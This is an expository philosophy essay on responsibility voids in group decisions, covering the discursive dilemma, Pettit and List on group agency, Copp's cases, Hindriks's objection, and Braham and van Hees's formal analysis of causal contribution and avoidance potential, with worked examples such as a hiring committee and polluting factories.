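# Responsibility Voids: Can a Group Decision Cause Harm for Which No One Is Responsible?

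## What a responsibility void is

A responsibility void occurs when several people's choices lead to an outcome for which none of them is individually responsible. Committees, companies and governments all combine many people's choices into a single result. Philosophers, computer scientists and social choice theorists (who study how groups turn individual opinions into collective decisions) disagree about whether the rules for combining choices can produce harm for which no one is responsible.

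Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, describe a committee of three members, A, B and C, who must decide whether to interview a candidate for an academic post. Each member says whether she is a good researcher, whether she is a good teacher, and whether she will do her administrative duties, but they don't vote on the invitation itself. The committee invites her if and only if each criterion gets a yes from a majority. A doubts her research, B doubts her teaching, and C doubts that she will do her administrative duties.

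| | A | B | C | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is she a good researcher? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is she a good teacher? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Will she do the administration? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should she be invited? | No | No | No | Yes |

For each of the three members, the last row shows what their own opinions imply. In a direct vote, all three would have voted against the invitation. Under the rule in use, a majority of two to one favours her on each criterion, so the committee invites her. A committee that votes by majority on each premise can thus reach a conclusion that every member rejects. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this pattern the discursive dilemma. Legal theorists had already found it in courts and called it the "doctrinal paradox".

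Suppose the invitation proves to be a mistake. A can point out that she voted against the candidate's research and lost. B and C, who outvoted her on that question, can reply that they also thought the candidate unfit, but on other grounds. All three voted as they believed, and nobody miscounted the votes. Pettit concludes that none of them is responsible for the mistake, while others think that all of them are.

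### Three meanings of "no one is responsible"

A responsibility void exists when no one is responsible for a failure. People may also say that no one is responsible when they have not found out who is, or when several people share the responsibility, but these cases are not voids.

The difficulty of finding out who is responsible is usually called the problem of many hands, a name given by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) wrote that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for political outcomes". He thought the usual responses, which rely on hierarchy or on the collective as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to keep the focus on individuals, looking at what each official caused and whether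 the official acted voluntarily.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, cites the official report on the attacks of September 11, 2001, as an example of ending the search for responsible individuals too early. The commission deliberately assigned no individual blame, and its report uses phrases such as "information was not shared", which don't identify who failed to share it. Part of Thompson's advice is to describe the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused all the environmental harm from a massive oil spill, but an investigator may well be able to find the people who skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. He also rejects holding only the organisation responsible, because its members will suffer many of the consequences anyway, and because treating them as a group either blames or excuses everyone regardless of what each did.

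When several people share responsibility, somebody is responsible, but it is hard to say how much responsibility each person bears. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, call this "diffusion". Responsibility can also fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. The shares may also add up to too little. Thompson thinks that after a disaster such as a financial crisis, one could blame everyone as far as possible and still find that the harm exceeds the sum of what the individuals did. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the philosophical literature, defines a gap in terms of a similar shortfall, where leading theories can assign less responsibility than robust intuitions call for. By that definition, a gap can exist even when some people are partly responsible.

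A void is stricter than the problem of many hands, because it leaves no responsible individual at all. The committee shows the difference. It has only three members and a complete record of their votes, so an investigator would have nothing left to discover and would still find no one to hold responsible. Duijf and Van De Putte therefore treat the void as a separate problem, the "problem of no hands", a label that comes from Pettit. Others regard it as one facet of Thompson's problem of many hands. Keeping the two apart seems wiser, because better evidence can reduce the problem of many hands but cannot reduce a void.

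The harm in a responsibility void must also come from people's choices, not from bad luck alone. If a storm destroys a house despite everyone's reasonable precautions, the owner may look for someone to hold responsible, but Da Silva remarks that all parties to the debate agree this would be unreasonable.

### The conditions on individual responsibility

Whether the committee's mistake is a void depends on what makes an individual responsible for an outcome. Most of the literature uses some version of three conditions, which Braham and van Hees (2009) call canonical in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. The person must have acted as an agent, able to plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong. Her conduct must have contributed causally to the outcome. And she must have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing.

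Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, give an example of each condition failing. Someone who makes a mess while sleepwalking is not responsible for it because they lack agency. Someone who had no part in President Kennedy's assassination is not responsible for his death because they did not causally contribute to it. A bank teller is not responsible for a robbery that she could not have stopped, or could have stopped only by seriously risking her life.

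The last condition requires that the person had a way to keep her own conduct from contributing to the harm. She may have had one even if the harm would have happened anyway. The condition also contains the word "reasonable", so the definition includes a value judgement. Not everyone accepts the condition. Since a 1969 paper by Harry Frankfurt, philosophers have argued over whether responsibility requires that a person could have done otherwise.

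In the committee's case, the only condition in doubt is whether the members had an opportunity to avoid contributing. All three are competent adults, so they meet the agency condition. Each also contributed causally, as the table shows. Every criterion passed with exactly two votes, the minimum, so if any member had changed one of her yes votes to a no, the candidate would have failed that criterion and not been invited. Member A, for example, could have blocked the invitation by ticking "no" for teaching, but she believed the candidate was a good teacher and would have had to misreport her opinion. If a conscientious committee member can reasonably be expected to do that, all three members meet the conditions and there is no void. There is a void if honest voting was the only acceptable course, because then none of them had an acceptable way to avoid contributing.

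### Game forms

Theorists describe committees and other ways of deciding together as game forms so that they can compare them. A game form is the rules of an interaction, which specify what each person can choose and which outcome follows from each combination of choices. It is written (S₁, …, Sₙ, π), where Sᵢ is the set of options open to person i and the function π assigns an outcome to every combination of options, one per person. The rules may be legal, like a voting rule, or physical, like a limit on how much weight two people can lift. A game form doesn't include people's preferences, and adding them makes it a game in the usual sense.

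*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example with two factories, A and B, on the same river. It takes 15 kg of pollutant to kill the fish. Each factory has a stock of pollutant and decides whether to dump it or hold it back, without knowing the other's decision. The table gives the outcomes for three pairs of stocks, which make three game forms with the same players and options.

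| A's choice | B's choice | A has 20 kg, B has 10 kg | Each has 10 kg | Each has 20 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dump | Dump | Fish die | Fish die | Fish die |
| Dump | Hold back | Fish die | Fish live | Fish die |
| Hold back | Dump | Fish live | Fish live | Fish die |
| Hold back | Hold back | Fish live | Fish live | Fish live |

Suppose that both factories dump. Jiang and Naumov hold a factory responsible if it had an option that would have kept the fish alive whatever the other factory did. With stocks of 20 and 10 kg, only A had such an option. With 10 kg each, both had one, so they share the responsibility. With 20 kg each, neither had one, because the other factory's pollutant would have been enough to kill the fish on its own. The death of the fish is then a responsibility void, even though both factories dump and the fish die in all three cases and only the function π differs.

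In the case with 20 kg each, however, the three conditions of the previous section lead to the opposite verdict. Neither factory could have saved the fish, but each could have held back its pollutant, which would then have contributed nothing to their death. If it was reasonable to expect the factories to do this, both are responsible. So a game form specifies which outcome each combination of actions leads to, but the verdict still depends on whether "could have done otherwise" means that a person could have prevented the harm or that she could have avoided contributing to it.

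The hiring committee is a larger object of the same kind. With three yes-or-no criteria each member has 2³ = 8 possible ballots, which makes 8³ = 512 combinations. Of these, 64 lead to an invitation, and in exactly six of the 64 every member's own ballot amounts to a rejection. (These are counts, not probabilities. How often the pattern turns up in practice depends on how real opinions hang together.)

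Whether an outcome is a responsibility void can depend on what the game form includes and how the harm is described. Braham and van Hees give the case of a committee member who voted against the decision that her committee took. If the game form covers only the vote, she may well not be responsible. If it also includes the founding of the committee, she may be, since there might have been no vote had she not agreed to join. The description of the harm matters in an example from *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), where three factories act at once and put the fish in three lakes at risk. If the harm is the death of the fish in Lake B, one factory could have avoided it by dumping its pollutant in Lake A. But if avoiding the harm means keeping the fish alive in all three lakes, no factory had a choice that would guarantee this, so none is responsible. A claim that an event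 is a void therefore needs to specify the people involved, their options and the exact outcome.

### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

In ordinary speech, "responsible" covers several relations between a person and a harm. Being causally responsible means only having contributed to the harm. Moral responsibility, in the sense that matters for voids, also requires the other conditions. Braham and van Hees illustrate the difference with a driver who gives up his car to an armed hijacker. The hijacker uses it as the getaway car in a bank robbery, and innocent people are injured. The driver contributed to their injuries, but nobody could reasonably demand that he risk being killed by refusing.

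Blame is a reaction to a person, and moral responsibility for a harm is one ground for it. But responsibility and blame don't always go together. A committee member who is morally responsible for an excellent appointment deserves credit. People also blame too much, or blame the wrong person. And someone who took a reckless risk may deserve blame for it even if, by luck, it contributed to no harm.

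Legal liability determines who must pay or face a penalty, and the law can impose it without settling who was morally at fault. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the American government held BP responsible for managing the clean-up and compensating the victims. Thompson notes that four years later, investigations and legal proceedings had still not fully settled which companies and individuals were responsible for the spill. A company's payment may meet the victims' needs, but it does not show that any individual was morally responsible, so it does not remove a responsibility void.

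The responsibility described so far concerns the past. Collins, in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, adds prospective responsibility, or duties about what to do from now on. We can assign an official to prevent the next failure without deciding who was responsible for the last one.

### The other "responsibility gap"

Many authors call a responsibility void a "responsibility gap", but that phrase also has a second use that has little to do with committees. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) distinguish the first use, in which the design of a collective decision leaves no single agent accountable for the outcome, from the second, in which whoever or whatever did the harm lacks moral agency. Small children and animals lack it, and many people think machines do too. The second use goes back to Matthias's article *The responsibility gap* (2004), on machines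 that learn. One of its examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images and may tell a healthy patient that she is ill. Matthias argued that if the people behind such a machine cannot predict what it will do, traditional ideas of responsibility do not apply to them, and the machine cannot be held responsible in their place.

That problem can arise with one machine and one user. In the hiring committee, by contrast, everyone involved is a full moral agent, and any problem with responsibility comes from how the rules combine their choices. "Void" is the safer term for this second kind of problem.

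### The positions

Pettit, partly in work with Christian List, holds that voids are real and that the group, as an agent in its own right, must answer for them. Braham and van Hees reply that, under a proper formal analysis of causation and avoidance, individuals are responsible in most of the supposed cases. They later proved that any procedure without a dictator (a person who can bring about any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do) either permits voids or allows responsibility to fragment. According to Duijf and Van De Putte, whether voids can occur depends on how the procedure gets from criteria to a decision. Naumov and Tao count a person as responsible only if that person could at some point have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. They find that when everyone can see all earlier moves, a procedure is free of voids only if, in every possible course of events, some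 single person at some point has the power to dictate the result.

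## The view that voids are real and the group must answer for them

Pettit made the case for this view in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). One of his examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, recalls that an inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the company that ran the ferry, yet nobody bore legal responsibility proportionate to the deaths. Liability required a guilty individual, so the sloppiness of the company as a whole was not grounds for it.

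The ferry left port with its bow doors open while the crewman who should have closed them was asleep. The inquiry criticised him and several of his superiors, so the case isn't a void in the strict sense. Pettit complains that the individuals' share of the blame fell short of the harm. He relies on the discursive dilemma for his stronger claim that a group can be at fault when none of its members is.

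### The firm that cuts its own pay

Pettit imagines a company owned by its employees. They must decide whether to take a pay cut to fund a safety measure, such as protection against electrocution. They agree to settle three questions by majority: whether the danger is serious, whether the measure would be effective, and whether they could bear the loss of pay. They will take the cut if and only if all three answers are yes.

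Say there are three employees. A thinks the measure would not work, B thinks the danger is slight, and C thinks the loss would be too much to bear. Each says yes to the other two questions. As with the hiring committee, every question passes by two votes to one, so the firm cuts pay even though all three think it should not.

Now suppose the decision does harm. The danger really was slight, and the lost pay drives some of the employees' families into debt. The families can complain to A, B and C, but each has the same defence as a member of the hiring committee, and can add that everyone had accepted the rule. Pettit argues that the families still have someone to blame, the firm, because it made its own decision on grounds it had accepted and could have decided otherwise.

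Pettit first sets out the conditions that make any agent fit to be held responsible, then argues that an organised group can meet them, and finally argues that its members may have excuses that the group lacks. If he is right on all three points, blaming only individuals will sometimes leave some or all of the blame unassigned.

### Conditions that a group could meet

Pettit holds that an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions. It must be an autonomous agent facing a choice in which something good or bad, right or wrong, is at stake; it must have the understanding and evidence to judge the options; and it must have enough control to choose on the basis of that judgement. List uses a close variant (moral agency, relevant information and free choice) and treats the conditions as jointly sufficient. Neither set of conditions includes having a brain or a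 body, so whether a firm is fit to be held responsible depends on how its members have organised it.

The condition about judgement is the easiest for a group to meet. A board can put a moral question on its agenda and vote on it as it would on a factual one, and List sees no reason why a corporation should be less able than a person to find out what harm its plans would do.

Control is harder to establish, because a firm acts only through human beings, and the manager who signs an order may seem to have all the control. Pettit replies with the analogy of water boiling in a sealed flask. If the flask cracks, a particular molecule triggers the crack, but the temperature of the water made it nearly certain that some molecule would. In that sense, the temperature also explains the crack. Similarly, a firm can arrange its procedures so that someone will carry out its decision. If one manager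 is ill, another will sign. Both the manager and the firm therefore control the act, but at different levels.

The comparison shows that control at two levels is possible, but not that the manager has an excuse, and Pettit doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks people who carry out a group's decisions usually answer for their own part in them.

### Why a group cannot simply follow its majorities

The remaining condition is that the group must be an agent. Many people would say that a group's "opinion" is only shorthand for what most of its members think. List quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that talking about a group's beliefs is always an indirect way of talking about its members' beliefs.

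The pay cut is a counterexample. If the firm took the majority view on every question, including the cut itself, it would hold that the danger is serious, that the measure is effective, that the loss is bearable, that these three things together require a cut, and that there should be no cut. Nobody can act on that set of opinions, so the firm has to overrule a majority somewhere. It can either accept the cut, which every member rejects, or give up one of the three answers that most members accept.

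Groups that never vote on premises can run into the same problem over time. Pettit describes a political party whose members vote at separate meetings on raising taxes, defence spending and other spending. One majority may oppose higher taxes, another may favour more defence spending and a third may favour more spending elsewhere, even though each member's own budget adds up. At the third meeting, the party must either go against the majority or promise voters something impossible.

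Requiring larger majorities is of limited help. With three premises, a majority of members is sure to accept all three only if more than five-sixths of them accept each one, and a group that required so much agreement would often have no view.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no method of combining members' judgements can meet three conditions and always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements. The method must work whatever consistent opinions the members hold, and it must give every member's judgement the same weight. The group's judgement on each proposition must also depend only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. The result applies to any group of two or more people who must judge at least two separate propositions and some compound of them, such as "both are true". Majority voting fails because it can produce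 contradictions. The pay-cut rule avoids them by treating propositions differently, since the members' votes settle the premises and logic settles the conclusion.

List and Pettit infer that a group which keeps its judgements consistent, and acts on them over time, has a point of view that no one can derive from its members' views question by question, and that it is therefore, in their sense, an agent in its own right. List adds an argument from social science. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit based on their beliefs about the market, and some theorists of international relations treat states in a similar way. If the best explanations have to treat groups as agents, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think that these agents are real.

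The second argument does little to show that a group can be responsible. By List's own definition, even a thermostat can count as a very simple agent, because it registers the temperature, has a target and acts to reach it. A firm's capacity to make moral judgements and be guided by them makes it a candidate for blame, and that capacity has to be shown for each firm.

Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, objects more directly to the first argument. He accepts that a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members believes. But he argues that the conclusion comes from the members' beliefs about the premises and a rule they accept, so a full description of the members and their rule leaves nothing out. He rejects consistency as the test of agency. In his view, a group would count as an agent on a par with a person only if we could not analyse its attitudes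 in terms of its members' attitudes, and he finds no example of such a group. He also doubts that consistency keeps groups together. People care about conclusions, such as whether a criminal is punished, so a group that kept reaching conclusions its members rejected would probably not last long, even if it was consistent.

List agrees that what a group does depends entirely on what its members do, but he denies that this makes the group's actions theirs. A person's actions depend on her muscles and her visual cortex, yet she is the one who performs them. List recognises that the comparison is imperfect, because employees are agents and muscles are not. He replies that even if some part of the brain were replaced by a system that was itself an agent, the person's actions would still be her own. How far one accepts this probably depends on what one means by "agent". The two sides are closer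 than they sound on the point that matters for voids, since both allow that a firm can commit itself to something that no one in it favours.

### Why the members may have an excuse

If a group can act only through its members, and those members are themselves fit to be held responsible, it seems that some of them must be responsible for whatever the group does.

Pettit thinks that members are often responsible for what their group does, but sometimes only partly or not at all. They may have no way of knowing what their separate contributions add up to. They may act under pressure that would excuse anyone. Or each may see correctly that her own contribution makes no difference. In the pay-cut case, the excuse is that each employee opposed the decision and could have stopped it only by misreporting an opinion. Braham and van Hees disagree with Pettit mainly about whether it was reasonable to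 expect her to do that.

List considers two general rules for passing a group's responsibility on to its members. Under the first, members are responsible for the difference they knowingly made. This rule excuses too many people, because when a motion passes by a wide margin no single vote changes the result, so even its strongest supporters bear no responsibility. List therefore thinks a subtler test of causal contribution is needed. Under the second, members are responsible if they knowingly voted for the decision. This rule works for ordinary majority votes but fails for decisions like the pay cut, where nobody voted for the result. In List's own example, a court's three judges find a defendant liable for breach of contract in this way, although each of them thinks he is not liable.

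List concludes that no general scheme can always distribute a group's responsibility among its members. The court example is a void only if a judge who did not vote for a verdict cannot be responsible for it, and he concedes that dropping this assumption complicates the analysis. He also accepts that managers may be responsible for carrying out a group's decisions, directors and shareholders for authorising them, and founders for designing the organisation, as long as they acted knowingly and voluntarily. But he denies that these shares must add up to the group's responsibility.

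### Copp's cases

In a 2007 article, the philosopher David Copp defended a similar claim without relying on votes alone. He distinguished two degrees of responsibility. An agent is responsible "pro tanto" for an act if there is a moral basis for blaming or praising the agent that would suffice if there were no excuse or justification. An agent is responsible "all things considered" if that basis still stands once every excuse and justification is considered. Botting uses the distinction to separate a weak thesis from a strong one. On the weak thesis, a group can be responsible all things considered while its members are responsible only pro tanto. On the strong thesis, a group can be responsible when no member is responsible even pro tanto. The weak thesis would be enough for a void, since someone with a full excuse isn't responsible all things considered, which is the relevant sense here.

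In Copp's first case, kidnappers threaten to kill a prime minister unless she releases a dangerous prisoner. Only she has the authority to do it, and she gives in. Copp argues that the threat to her life excuses her but not the government, in whose name she acted, so the government is to blame for the release even though she is not. Seumas Miller replied that she is morally responsible but not blameworthy. Kirk Ludwig thought she was blameworthy, because people who take that office accept that its duties come before their own safety, but he saw no point in actually blaming her. Botting sides with Copp because he thinks a private reason can excuse a person without excusing the institution. Even if they are right, the release is not a void, because the kidnappers, who are individuals, are plainly responsible for it.

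In the second, closer case, a prison board votes on a plan to improve security. Carol votes for it, while Bob, Ted and Alice vote against, each for a private reason good enough to excuse them. The board rejects the plan, and a riot follows that the plan would have prevented. Copp blames the board for failing to act, but none of its members. Ludwig asked what we would say if Ted were the only member of the board and had the same excuse. It would seem odd to excuse Ted but still blame the board, and if we can't do that with one member, it is hard to see why we can with four. Botting answers that Ted's private reason is not a reason for the board, however many members it has.

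Ludwig's argument seems stronger. A board of one has no deliberation apart from Ted's, and blaming it after excusing him amounts to little more than saying that the prison still owes something to the people who were hurt. That may well be true, but the prison can owe them something without being morally at fault.

Copp's third case has the same pattern of opinions as the hiring committee case, except that the members also vote on the conclusion. The committee tells a lecturer that a majority finds him excellent in each of three areas, and then unanimously refuses him tenure. Copp considers this unfair and blames the university. He stipulates that the designers of the procedure could not reasonably have foreseen the problem, to rule out the reply that they are at fault.

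Ludwig objected that this excuse works for the university too, since a group can't reasonably be expected to foresee what none of its members could. The university may still owe the lecturer some redress. Botting thinks Ludwig's objection assumes what it needs to prove, but he doesn't accept Copp's case either, because the members' excuse is that they followed the university's procedure. That is an institutional reason, not a private one, so the university can appeal to it as well. Copp answered his two critics in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis* (2012). The last of his three cases is the most like a void, and it is also the one in which the group's guilt is hardest to establish.

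### The argument from deficits

Pettit also has a practical argument, which doesn't depend on any single example. If only individuals ever have to answer for harm, people who want to profit from something harmful have a reason to form an organisation and divide the work so that each of them has an excuse. One doesn't know enough, another has too little control, and a third is under pressure from above. The result is a deficit, a harm for which the individuals' responsibility falls short. Holding the organisation responsible removes the incentive to organise this way, because a penalty on the organisation reaches the people who profit from it.

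He and List extend the argument to groups that are not yet fit to be held responsible. Parents sometimes treat teenagers as answerable for their conduct a little before they are, in the hope that they will become so. Holding a badly organised group responsible can likewise push its members to set up the procedures it lacks. List later suggested a stricter rule for dangerous industries, under which an organisation would have to show that it has such procedures before it received a charter or licence. Under that rule, the ferry company was either fit to answer for the deaths or should never have been allowed to run ferries. The penalties would be fines and restrictions on operating.

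List argues that none of this commits anyone to giving corporations rights for their own sake. He thinks corporations almost certainly have no conscious experience, so any rights they have must be justified by the good those rights do for conscious beings.

The argument from deficits supports the practice of holding groups responsible more than it supports a judgement of guilt. List warns against inferring that groups are responsible from the premises that voids would otherwise occur and that voids are undesirable. It may be an unfortunate fact that no one is responsible for some harms. He credits the philosopher Hein Duijf with a more careful reading, in which the two premises show only that our theory may need revising. We could deny that the voids exist, change the criteria for individual responsibility, or accept groups as responsible agents.

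People who set up an organisation to escape blame are responsible for setting it up, so the argument's most vivid cases are not voids. The argument applies better to organisations that have come to shield their members from blame without anyone intending it. And a government that only wanted to remove the incentive to set up such organisations could make companies pay for the harm they cause without deciding whether they are morally at fault.

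### Hindriks's objection

In *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation* (2009), Frank Hindriks challenged the inference from the discursive dilemma to the members' innocence. He argued that Pettit and others pay too little attention to how we assess individuals. We consider how well a person assessed the reasons that bore on the final decision, as well as whether she supported it. If her assessment was flawed, she may be responsible for what followed even if she opposed the outcome.

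The objection is quite damaging when applied to the pay cut. The cut was a mistake because the danger was slight, as B said. A and C said the danger was serious, and their two votes decided that question. They opposed the cut for other reasons, but this does little to excuse them because those reasons weren't what made it wrong. If they were careless in judging the danger, the families can blame A and C.

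Suppose the three questions are the right test of whether to cut pay. If the firm wrongly decides to cut pay, a majority answered yes to at least one question whose true answer was no. If it wrongly decides against a cut, the true answer to every question was yes, but a majority answered no to at least one. So whenever the procedure gives the wrong result, most members were wrong about at least one question they voted on.

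Hindriks went on to propose a method for distributing corporate responsibility to the individual members. If flawed assessments make members responsible, their votes on the separate questions should show who is responsible. In the pay-cut case, A and C would be responsible and B would not. This also answers part of List's argument, since members can be responsible under a rule based on their judgements on the premises even when none are under a rule based on votes for the conclusion.

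But a mistake is not always a fault. A and C may have studied the evidence carefully and drawn a conclusion that any sensible person might have drawn. Hindriks's objection then doesn't apply to them, but this may not restore Pettit's void, because the firm now seems to have the same excuse. It accepted that the danger was serious because most of its members reasonably thought so, and it drew the conclusion that followed. If all of this was reasonable, the debt and hardship look more like bad luck than like something the firm did wrong.

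Pettit's view needs a case in which every individual judgement was reasonable but the group's decision was not, and such cases are possible. Suppose the evidence made each of the three claims 70 per cent likely, independently of the others. It may be reasonable to say yes to each, but the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. A firm that cuts pay on the basis of those three answers is therefore probably relying on at least one false claim. The fault lies in the rule for combining the answers, and whoever chose or kept that rule may be responsible for it. If no one could have seen the problem, Ludwig's question of how the firm could have seen it applies again.

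The best answer is that the firm had information that none of the three had alone. Anyone with all the ballots could have worked out that every employee opposed the cut. Pettit recommends that groups take provisional votes, check them for conflicts with earlier judgements, and vote again on how to resolve any conflict. A firm that works this way is a better candidate for responsibility than one that applies a rule mechanically. But its employees also learn what they are about to approve, so they can no longer say that the result was none of their doing. The group can be guilty alone only if it could have caught the mistake and none of its members could have. This could perhaps happen in a large organisation whose records, put together, would have revealed a danger that no one had the job of looking for, but it is much less plausible in a firm of three.

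### Where there is no group agent

Even if Pettit is right about firms, his remedy requires an organised group to hold responsible. List describes a freak accident in which an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians in a town centre leads to a stampede and people are hurt, although the pedestrians, the police and the local government did nothing wrong. The crowd cannot form a judgement or act on one, so there is no group agent to blame. He reports an argument that it is a mistake to speak of a void here, just as it would be after a natural disaster.

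Cooperation alone doesn't create a group agent either. Two people who carry a sofa downstairs share a plan, and neighbours who each contribute to a common good act collectively, but List sees no need to posit an agent beyond the individuals in these cases.

Suppose that several companies each cut back on safety because their rivals have, and the combined result is a disaster that none of them would have caused alone. Each company may be a group agent and may have to answer for its own conduct, but the companies together usually have no procedure for reaching a decision, no assets to fine and no licence for a regulator to withhold. Some philosophers think that people in an unorganised group can have a duty to organise, and so could be answerable for failing to do so. But if each company has a good excuse, on Pettit's view there is no further agent to blame.

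## The view that individuals are responsible after all

Pettit excuses committee members because they could have stopped the decision only by misreporting an opinion. Braham and van Hees think this excuse usually fails. In their view, Pettit concluded too quickly that individual responsibility falls short, because he had no formal analysis of how one person's choice connects to an outcome several people produce. They supplied one in two articles, *Responsibility Voids* (2011) and *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (*Mind*, 2012; circulated as a draft in 2009). They assume that the people involved are competent agents and try to make the other two conditions for responsibility precise: causal contribution and a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing.

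### Contributing to an outcome

The obvious test of whether someone contributed to an outcome, whether it would have happened without her, fails in cases of overdetermination, where there are more contributions than the result needs. Braham and van Hees imagine three walkers who find an injured jogger under a fallen tree. Two people are enough to lift the trunk, but all three lift it. If any one had stood aside, the other two would still have freed the jogger, so by this test none of them contributed. List ran into the same difficulty with motions that pass by a wide margin.

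Braham and van Hees instead use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test from legal theory. Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that together suffice for the result. Any two of the walkers are enough to free the jogger, and neither could do it alone. Each walker belongs to such a pair, so all three contributed.

To state the test formally, let A be the feature of the outcome that we are interested in, such as the jogger's being free, and treat it as the set of all outcomes that have this feature. Let T be any group of the people involved. Write π(T) for the set of outcomes that are still possible if the members of T act as they actually did and everyone else may do anything. Person i contributed to A if there is some group T, with i in it, for which

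π(T) ⊆ A, but π(T − i) ⊄ A.

That is, what the group did guarantees A, but it no longer does once we take away what i did.

The test doesn't count everyone who took part as a contributor. In the earlier example of two factories on a river, 15 kg of pollutant kills the fish. If A dumps 20 kg and B dumps 10 kg, only A contributed to the fish's death, because no sufficient set needs B's share. If each dumps 20 kg, both contributed, because each factory's pollutant is a sufficient set on its own.

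Beckers (2019), in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, objects that a game form leaves out how an outcome came about. Suppose two assassins shoot at the same victim, and the faster bullet kills him before the slower one arrives. The game form includes only that both fired and that either shot would have been enough, so the NESS test counts both assassins as causes, although only one killed him. Beckers keeps the test but applies it to each link in the chain of events between the act and the result. The slower bullet never hits a living person, which breaks the chain from that assassin to the death. Braham and van Hees acknowledge a similar problem with conditional plans, such as "shoot only if the poison has not been given", and recommend a model that includes the order of moves. The objection matters less for a committee that counts all its votes together, because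 no vote can arrive too late to have an effect.

### Avoidance potential

A person who contributed to a harm may still have had no acceptable way to avoid it. To make this condition precise, Braham and van Hees introduce the avoidance potential of a choice. This is the probability, given a person's beliefs about the others, that the choice will not causally contribute to a given result. The formula in Braham and van Hees's later article, *Voids or Fragmentation*, is

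ρᵢ(A, s) = Σ pᵢ(s₋ᵢ).

Here s is one of person i's options, s₋ᵢ is a combination of choices by all the others, and pᵢ(s₋ᵢ) is the probability that i gives to that combination. The sum covers only the combinations in which s would not contribute to A. (The 2009 draft simply counted combinations, and included only those that rational players might produce.)

A person is responsible for A if she contributed to it and some eligible alternative had a higher avoidance potential than the option she chose. An eligible alternative is another option she could reasonably be expected to take.

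A committee of three decides a motion by simple majority. One member thinks the other two will vote independently of each other, and that each is equally likely to vote yes or no. The table shows when her vote would contribute to the motion passing.

| The other two votes | Probability | Would her yes contribute? | Would her no contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | Yes | No |
| Yes, no | 1/4 | Yes | No |
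| No, yes | 1/4 | Yes | No |
| No, no | 1/4 | No | No |

A yes vote fails to contribute only when both of the others vote no, so its avoidance potential is 1/4. A no vote can never be part of a majority for yes, so its avoidance potential is 1. A voter who votes yes is therefore responsible if the motion passes, provided that voting no was eligible. This is true even if the vote was unanimous and no single vote changed the outcome, because each yes vote was a necessary part of a pair that was enough to pass the motion.

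She also can't escape responsibility by saying that the motion was bound to pass. If she was certain that the others would both vote yes, the avoidance potential of voting yes falls to 0, but that of voting no is still 1. Braham and van Hees reach the same conclusion about two snipers who shoot a victim at the same moment. Each is responsible for the death even if he knew that the other would fire, because his own conduct would not have contributed to the death if he had held his fire.

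One of Braham and van Hees's examples fits this reasoning badly. Joan wants to go to a wedding with two friends. One friend has decided to go to a concert, and the other will go to the wedding only if all three do, so Joan goes to the cinema with her. Braham and van Hees find it counterintuitive to hold Joan responsible for the fact that the three friends weren't at the wedding together. But if Joan had gone to the wedding, she would not have contributed to that fact, just as a sniper who held his fire would not have contributed to the death. Their rule therefore seems to make her responsible. Perhaps the cases differ because people have a strong duty to avoid contributing to a killing but no such duty to avoid contributing to a spoiled outing. The definition doesn't include such duties, so it would need an addition to distinguish the two cases.

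The rule also applies where there is no vote. In the "tragedy of the commons", herders share a pasture, each does best by grazing as many animals as possible, and together they ruin it. If a group of herders has just enough animals to ruin the pasture, each of them contributed by the NESS test, because the others' animals would not have been enough without hers. Suppose each expected the others to graze without limit and could have cut her herd by enough to stop contributing. Her actual choice then had an avoidance potential of 0 and the smaller herd had one of 1, so she is responsible. A herder has an excuse if her family would have starved with the smaller herd, because that option would not be eligible.

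### The hiring committee again

Suppose that A, the hiring committee member who doubts the candidate's research, thinks B and C are each equally likely to cast any of the eight possible ballots, which makes 64 combinations. Three of A's possible ballots then have the following avoidance potentials.

| A's answers on research, teaching and administration | Combinations in which A contributes to the invitation | Avoidance potential |
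|---|---|---|
| No, yes, yes (her honest opinion) | 8 of 64 | 7/8 |
| No, no, yes | 2 of 64 | 31/32 |
| No, no, no | 0 of 64 | 1 |

With her honest ballot, A contributes when B and C both approve the research and at least one of them approves each of the other criteria, unless they both approve everything and so don't need her votes. If she votes no on everything, she can never contribute.

These numbers depend on what A expects of B and C, but a ballot with three noes has an avoidance potential of 1 whatever she expects. Her honest ballot has a lower one if she thinks there is any chance it will help the candidate get invited. The same is true of B and C. All three contributed to the invitation and had an option with a higher avoidance potential. If that option was eligible, all three are responsible, and there is no responsibility void.

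A doesn't need to misreport everything. One false "no" on teaching raises the avoidance potential from 7/8 to 31/32, which is enough because the rule requires only that some eligible alternative was better. Braham and van Hees don't measure how responsible a person is, although they remark that the avoidance potential would be a natural basis for doing so.

### Is it reasonable to expect an insincere vote?

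Braham and van Hees grant in the 2009 draft that Pettit is right if an insincere vote is not eligible. They object that he never says whether such a vote is eligible. He assumes that the members vote as they judge, without arguing that they ought to.

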